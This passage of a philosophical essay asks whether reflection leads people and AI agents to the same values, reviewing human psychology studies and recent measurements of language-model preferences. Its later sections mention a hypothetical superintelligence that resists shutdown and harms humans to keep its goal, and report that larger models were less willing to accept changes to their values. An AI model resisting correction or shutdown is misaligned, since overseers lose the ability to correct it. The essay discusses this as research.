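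Cushman gives a good reason to think that rationalized beliefs need not be arbitrary. His theory supports the idea that agents would converge on facts that bear on survival. But it predicts that their ends would depend on where they started, since the desires people construct would reflect the instincts, habits and norms they happen to have.

### Freedom, equality and a brother

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach came closer than anyone else to changing people's values by showing them an inconsistency. His 1973 book The Nature of Human Values describes the method, which he called self-confrontation. Students at Michigan State University ranked eighteen values by importance, including freedom and equality. Rokeach called these terminal values, meaning goals people want to reach rather than ways of behaving. They therefore resemble final ends more than a price for an unpleasant noise does.

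Some of the students then saw that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh on the same list. The experimenter remarked that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher than opponents did, and invited them to compare their own rankings. Months later, these students ranked equality higher than before, and they still did after more than a year. They were also more likely than a control group to respond to an invitation to join the NAACP, the civil rights organization.

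That is a very long-lasting effect for a single short session, and it makes premise 1 more plausible, since something does seem to have acted on people's ends. But ranking freedom above equality is not inconsistent, and libertarians do it on principle. The students had a conflict only if they accepted the experimenter's interpretation, that they wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to everyone else's. This interpretation also suggested how to resolve the conflict. A student could have restored consistency by caring less about freedom, or by deciding that equality was unimportant. Instead, students ranked equality higher without ranking freedom lower. The direction of the change probably owes as much to the interpretation, and to what a decent student in the late 1960s hoped to be, as to coherence.

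In 1979 Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube repeated the effect on a larger scale with The Great American Values Test, a half-hour television program broadcast in part of Washington State. Viewers came to rank equality higher, and gave more money to causes connected with the values in the program, than people in a similar city where it was not shown. The program again told viewers what their rankings implied. To separate coherence from persuasion, an experimenter would have to present the same rankings but draw the opposite lesson from them, perhaps that people who rank equality high must care little about other people's liberty, and see whether values moved the other way. If they did, Rokeach's method would be an example of frame dependence.

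Some values resist this sort of pressure. "But He's My Brother" (Lee and Holyoak, 2020) reports experiments on family obligation in which people stayed loyal to a brother who had done wrong, even though this was inconsistent with their other moral judgments. Many people think that being someone's brother gives one reasons that a stranger lacks. If they are right, those who stayed loyal responded to a good reason by remaining inconsistent. Marius's mother relied on the same kind of loyalty. She saved a stranger because there was one person she would not give up, whatever else she had to revise.

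### Whether reflection makes people more alike

People's values can improve or come into agreement without the other happening. If half a town gives up a cruel practice and the other half keeps it, the town's values are better on average but more divided. If the reformers then lose heart and resume the practice, the town agrees again, but its values are worse. The values of Rokeach's students may have improved, but a defender of convergence needs evidence that reflection leads people with different ends to agree.

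Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, found that making their opinions more coherent can lead people to disagree more. They asked 251 people to imagine leading a poor country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued that the mine would create jobs and that human welfare should come first, and the other that it would create few jobs and that the environment should come first. Participants rated each of the fourteen claims in these arguments separately before they knew about the mine, and again after deciding. They split almost evenly, with 132 against the mine and 118 for it. The two groups had similar opinions at the start, but these moved well apart as participants brought them into line with their decisions.

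The second experiment, with 600 students, suggests that the conflict between the values caused this, since the information alone did not. Opinions moved apart in the same way when students read the advisers' arguments but gave no verdict until afterwards. They did not move apart when students read about the country's coal, poverty and environment without anyone setting these against one another. Unlike the libel case, this one included claims about what a government should care about most. But the researchers averaged these with claims about jobs and other facts, so the result does not show how much of the movement was in people's values, and it covers only half an hour of thought.

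A university course is a fairer test of reflection. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of moral philosophy and compared them with 62 who did not take the course. The students gave their views on twelve issues the course covered, including abortion, eating meat and reparations for slavery. The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the others', and they were more likely to switch sides. The students were not randomly assigned to the course, but the two groups started with similar opinions and similar attitudes to reasoning.

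The students who changed their views most were those who came to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was linked to greater confidence, but not to changing one's mind. Oktar and colleagues suggest that the arguments gave students reason to doubt their first reactions, which would be a legitimate way of responding to reasons. But the main analysis measured how far each student moved and ignored the direction, so the same figures could have come from a class that became more united or more divided.

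In shorter experiments, too, people respond to arguments but don't all reach the same conclusion. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) describes a study in which people read a story about consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn at once and keep condemning whatever anyone says. A strong argument in the siblings' defense persuaded people more than a weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. This is direct evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject that disgusts them, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that moral reasoning only defends a judgment already made. In another experiment in the same paper, people who first worked through puzzles that reward reflection gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

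Reflection had a different effect in three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, described in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). The experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants. Those who thought about reasons for their answers paid more attention to moral norms, such as the norm against causing harm, than those who went with their intuitions. They also paid more attention to costs and benefits in only one experiment. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of. A utilitarian could cite the puzzle results as support and a Kantian could cite these, but neither set of results is large or consistent enough to settle much. Rehren and Blunden cite a review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection, most of which showed no significant effect on moral judgment.

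### Agreement across countries and centuries

Perhaps no experiment lasts long enough to show whether people respond to good reasons. Smith's optimism in 1994 rested on history, and the philosopher Michael Huemer has since made the historical case in more detail. In his 2016 article "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics", he argues that moral opinion has moved in a liberal direction over many centuries and in many different societies. Societies that once accepted slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women came to reject them. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly overcome the biases that kept them from seeing this. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to have caused the change, and that if cultures were drifting, we would expect them to drift in different directions.

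If Huemer is right, reasoning about values can work somewhat like science, in that people who start far apart can reach the same answers because those answers are true. Such agreement would be much better evidence for convergence than a change of mind about a boxcar, but it would be evidence for convergence through substantive rationality, not through coherence alone.

Societies can change their values in the same direction without sharing an insight, however. Rich and powerful countries became liberal early, and others may have copied them, traded with them or given in to them. Growing wealth may also have made people everywhere less frightened and more generous. Rehren and Blunden say that to credit moral reasoning with such changes, a historian would need to show that the people who changed their values had first learned new facts or heard the arguments. The historian would also have to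 rule out common causes, such as prosperity, education or pressure to conform.

It is especially easy to mistake which came first, learning the facts or changing one's moral view. People who spend time with members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against them. They may have become less prejudiced by learning about the group, or already been less prejudiced and sought out its members for that reason. Access to facts also does not guarantee that people learn them. Rehren and Blunden note that average scientific knowledge has hardly risen in the three decades since the internet made it easy to acquire.

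They claim only that nobody knows whether reasoning played a part. They also set aside the possibility that a few people reason their way to a better view and everyone else picks it up through law, fashion or respect for the famous. Something like this may well have happened with slavery. If so, ending slavery was no less of an improvement, but most people who now agree that it was wrong came to that view by Hubin's route, by adopting the opinions of those around them.

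In "Worldwide Divergence of Values" (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values moved further apart over those forty years, while education, travel and communication expanded greatly. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, but countries near one another became more alike.

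The people who answered these surveys were not ideal reasoners, so their answers can't refute a claim about ideal reasoners. The gap might also be temporary. If every country is moving toward tolerance and some are moving faster, the distance between them will grow until the faster ones slow down. Huemer could say that the West has seen more of the truth so far. A critic could say that each region is settling into its own habits, and that neighbors grow alike because they watch the same television. Both could accept every figure in the surveys. To decide between them, we would have to know whether more tolerance is an improvement. We can't learn that from how coherent the respondents are, because Western respondents could be as coherent as everyone else either way.

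## Whether findings about people apply to ideal or artificial agents

Neither the survey respondents nor the participants in the experiments on sacred values, boxcars and screeching noises were ideal reasoners. Defenders of convergence therefore have a strong reply to the human evidence. They can say that convergence is a claim about what fully rational agents would want, and that people whose answers change with the order or wording of a question are making mistakes. Similarly, if children get different totals when they add a column of figures from the top and from the bottom, they have made a mistake, and the column still has only one sum.

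Premise 4 is that other rational agents are like people in the relevant respect. If that respect is a tendency to be swayed by which boxcar case comes first, fully rational agents differ from people by definition. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't support the premise, because they would only document more human mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less affected than other academics, but this may show only that a doctorate doesn't make people fully rational.

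### Correcting mistakes without an answer book

A teacher can settle the children's sum by counting. The defender needs a similar way to correct people's values, and coherence may not provide one. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version of the disease problem, 800 people are at risk. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so both save 200 on average. Someone who gambles under one description and plays safe under the other is inconsistent. She could correct this by always playing safe or by always gambling, and standard decision theory permits either attitude to risk.

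The structural rule that the same choice should get the same answer however it's described therefore reveals the mistake but doesn't determine how to correct it. The same was true of Ravi's two beliefs about taxes.

Mistakes caused by the order in which someone meets cases are harder to detect. Robert's attitudes fit together at the end of either imaginary week, so he breaks no rule about how attitudes should fit at a single time. The defender has to add that the order should make no difference. That is reasonable, since the order is not a reason for anything, but it implies only that Robert went wrong in at least one of the weeks. If his options were on a par, as Chang would allow, he may not have gone wrong in either.

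An ideal agent could try to remove the influence of order by going through the cases in every possible order and keeping only the judgments that come out the same each time. Ten cases have more than 3.6 million orders, but an ideal agent could check them all. Robert has two cases, and the two orders lead to opposite judgments about whether to save Johnny, so this method would leave him with no view. Giving each order equal weight would produce a tie. He could also consider everything at once, but an exhaustive search for the most coherent set can end in a tie too, as it did in the simplest version of his scoring problem.

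Perhaps the defender should be stricter about which judgments people may start from. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes such a filter, drawing on the philosopher Norman Daniels. It removes judgments that people form in haste, under duress, from self-interest or through cognitive errors, and it requires time for reflection and knowledge of the relevant facts. This would rule out much of the experimental evidence, including answers that took less than a minute. It would not rule out either of the two hospital directors, one devoted to the patient in the next room and the other to what the hospital can do in twenty years, because both could be calm, well informed and unselfish.

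Excluding self-interest may well improve moral judgment, but it does so by favoring some concerns over others, not just by removing errors. Anyone who relies on it to produce agreement has therefore already decided part of what people should agree on. It also wouldn't exclude Caligula, because he welcomes his own suffering along with everyone else's.

Coherence helps correct mistakes when there is a fact to get right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links reflective equilibrium in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness. That makes sense if most of a model's judgments already carry some information about the facts, because making them agree lets the many good ones correct the few bad ones. The same could happen with values if most people's starting values were roughly right. Anyone who defends convergence on that assumption is relying on good starting values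 as well as on coherence.

### Two stable sets of ends

The objection from human error doesn't apply to start dependence. Suppose each of the two directors has considered every case in every order and under every description, and still wants what he wanted before. Neither has judged the same choice in two different ways, so no structural rule requires either to change what he wants. The defender could insist that one of them is mistaken, but their disagreement doesn't show that either is.

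Experiments on people have mostly found effects of order and wording, which an ideal agent might avoid. The clearest cases of stable, opposed ends are still imaginary, such as Caligula, Hubin's malevolent person and Smith's two philosophers. The objection therefore removes much of the human evidence against convergence. But the reply shows that defenders of convergence still can't rely on coherence to explain why agents who had stopped making mistakes would agree.

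### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Human evidence can still make convergence more or less probable without proving or refuting it. The size of the change depends on how likely people would be to agree if convergence were true and how likely they would be to agree if it were false. The table uses invented figures for three groups of people. In the last two columns, a number above 1 means the evidence makes convergence more probable, and a number below 1 means it makes convergence less probable.

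| Who is reasoning | Chance of agreement if convergence is true | Chance of agreement if it is false | Agreement multiplies the odds of convergence by | Disagreement multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried people with a similar upbringing | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| Careful, informed people with a similar upbringing | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| Careful, informed people with very different upbringings | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |

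Agreement among people with a similar upbringing is weak support for convergence, however carefully they reason. They have the same kind of body, fear many of the same things, and learned their values from one another, so they would probably agree about a lot even if reasoning did not lead to any particular ends. For example, everyone might dislike pain simply because humans evolved to dislike it.

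Disagreement among hurried people is weak evidence that ideal reasoners would disagree, since hurried people might well disagree even if ideal reasoners would not. The evidence is stronger if the people have the facts, know one another's arguments and have taken their time, because someone who thinks ideal reasoners would agree then has fewer mistakes to blame. Disagreement among careful people with a similar upbringing is especially hard for him to explain, since they had so many other reasons to agree.

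Some disagreements of this kind do persist. Dung cites a 2020 survey that asked philosophers about moral internalism. In the strong form he discusses, this is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, who have presumably read one another's work, 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism and 45 percent toward the opposite view. But they disagree about a theory, and philosophers on opposite sides could still want the same things.

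The defender of convergence may answer that even careful people are too far from ideal for their disagreements to matter. He could then lower the 90 percent in the table to 80, but this would mean that neither agreement nor disagreement in the second group is evidence about convergence. So he can't dismiss philosophers' disagreements as the product of limited minds and still treat the decline of slavery as a sign of where reason leads.

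The most informative group would be careful people with very different upbringings who had not influenced one another, and nobody has studied such a group. Huemer's history of liberal values would provide similar evidence if its societies had reached their conclusions separately, but many may have influenced one another. Even if such a group agreed, that would show agreement only among humans, whereas Smith's original theory required agreement among all possible rational agents.

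### Agents that evaluate their own goals

Findings about people apply to artificial agents only if those agents have final ends that reflection could change. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence guarantees that they would. In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the usual case for danger from superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes every important human ability, among them the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. They also argued that the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

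Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who consider such a machine dangerous expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realize this wouldn't also see the point of reflecting on its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could reflect on its goal and still keep it. Suppose a machine that wants to maximize paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and while it is deciding, its criterion is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal will nearly always produce more of them. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example,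 a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no motive to follow them. He gives two answers to the objection that people regularly revise their final goals. The first is that people's true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The second is that machines may differ from people. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward. If the reward determines the system's final goals, those goals don't depend on how well it reasons, whereas human goals may depend partly on reasoning.

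Both arguments are strongest for a machine with one clear goal. It has no conflicting final ends for coherence to reconcile, so studies of how people resolve such conflicts reveal little about it. It would still be a simple example of start dependence, because it would keep the goal it started with. If such an agent could be fully rational, it would refute convergence without any psychological evidence.

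Häggström's point about criteria is weaker for an agent with several vague ends. Robert can judge his rule about money by what it does to patients, and his concern for the greatest number of patients by what it requires him to do to Johnny, so he can revise either without a standard outside his own values. Häggström suggests that flexibility about goals may be a symptom of human confusion, and that people may not have final goals. He may be right, but a machine with mixed rewards and training data might be confused in the same way. The human evidence would then be more relevant to it than to the paperclip maximizer. The ends such a machine reaches might also depend on its starting point for a reason unrelated to human psychology, since even a very capable agent may have to settle for an approximation when it looks for its most coherent set of ends.

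If Müller and Cannon are right, more of the findings about people apply to machines, because every generally intelligent machine would at least be able to evaluate its goals. But if a machine evaluates each goal against its other goals, its conclusion will depend on what those other goals are. Machines would be more likely to agree if they could all recognize what was really worth wanting and were moved by it, but then substantive rationality would explain the agreement.

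Dung also leaves open whether developers could produce very broad abilities no matter what reward they used. If only a few kinds of reward would work, highly capable machines might have similar ends because of how developers had to train them, whether or not the machines ever resolved a conflict between values.

### What coherence scores measure

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models, including GPT-4o, with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average score μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), chosen so that a standard formula would match the answers as closely as possible:

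P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest had circular preferences less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models' values were also more alike, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on overlapping data. If so, the similarity is weak evidence that coherence leads agents to the same ends, just as agreement among people with a similar upbringing would be.

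Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test, which requires a model that prefers A to B to also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a better version never did worse than a poorer one.

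| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, so coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Reasoning raised the scores of all four of these models but lowered that of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

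Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered models points in a game that came with a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, and varied the severity of the penalty. In one version, the models could instead give up points for free time. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in six kinds of trade-off. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed what they considered meaningful coherence. But they classified a model that always took the most points as making no trade-off, and a model that cared only about points would behave that way. The instructions had also told the models to maximize points.

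Context also affects which outcomes language models prefer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed, but on average 61 percent of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between contexts. This resembles frame dependence, although the models may only have been guessing what each kind of reader expected.

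Some models also change their stated attitudes after writing an essay. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. It rated him more favorably after writing for him than after writing against him, by 4.2 standard deviations when it was told it could choose which essay to write and by 3.2 when it was ordered to write one. The researchers call this pattern humanlike, but a 39-laboratory replication by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) found no such effect of choice in people.

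Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that GPT-4o's ratings follow an essay's slant regardless of who wrote it, which suggests that the model is responding to the text rather than defending its own conduct. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), say that new data undermine this criticism. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reported that simulated agents changed their attitudes when built on psychological theories of attitude change, while a minimal agent showed no change in any experiment. An artificial agent's reactions may therefore depend heavily on its design.

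None of these scores shows whether a model has reached good ends, or the ends other agents would reach. Reversing the sign of every μ in the formula reverses every preference, and the formula fits the reversed answers just as well, so Caligula and the reformer would get the same score. Ajayi and colleagues' main measure would distinguish them, but only because the researchers had decided beforehand which version of each statement was better. Caligula could consistently reverse that order and still get a score near zero.

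A preference that fits the formula may not be an end that the model works toward. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared 8,400 pairs of work samples that models had produced for outcomes they rated higher or lower, and found that the models did not produce better work for the outcomes they preferred.

Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. This shows that developers can change a model's values, but not what the old and new versions would want after further reflection. To test that, researchers could give copies of one model different final ends, let each copy resolve its conflicts using the same facts and arguments, and measure whether their ends became more similar. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested were less willing to accept future changes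 to their values, which suggests that the copies' ends might stay different. But that result also comes from the models' choices between short descriptions, and a model might behave differently when resolving a real conflict.
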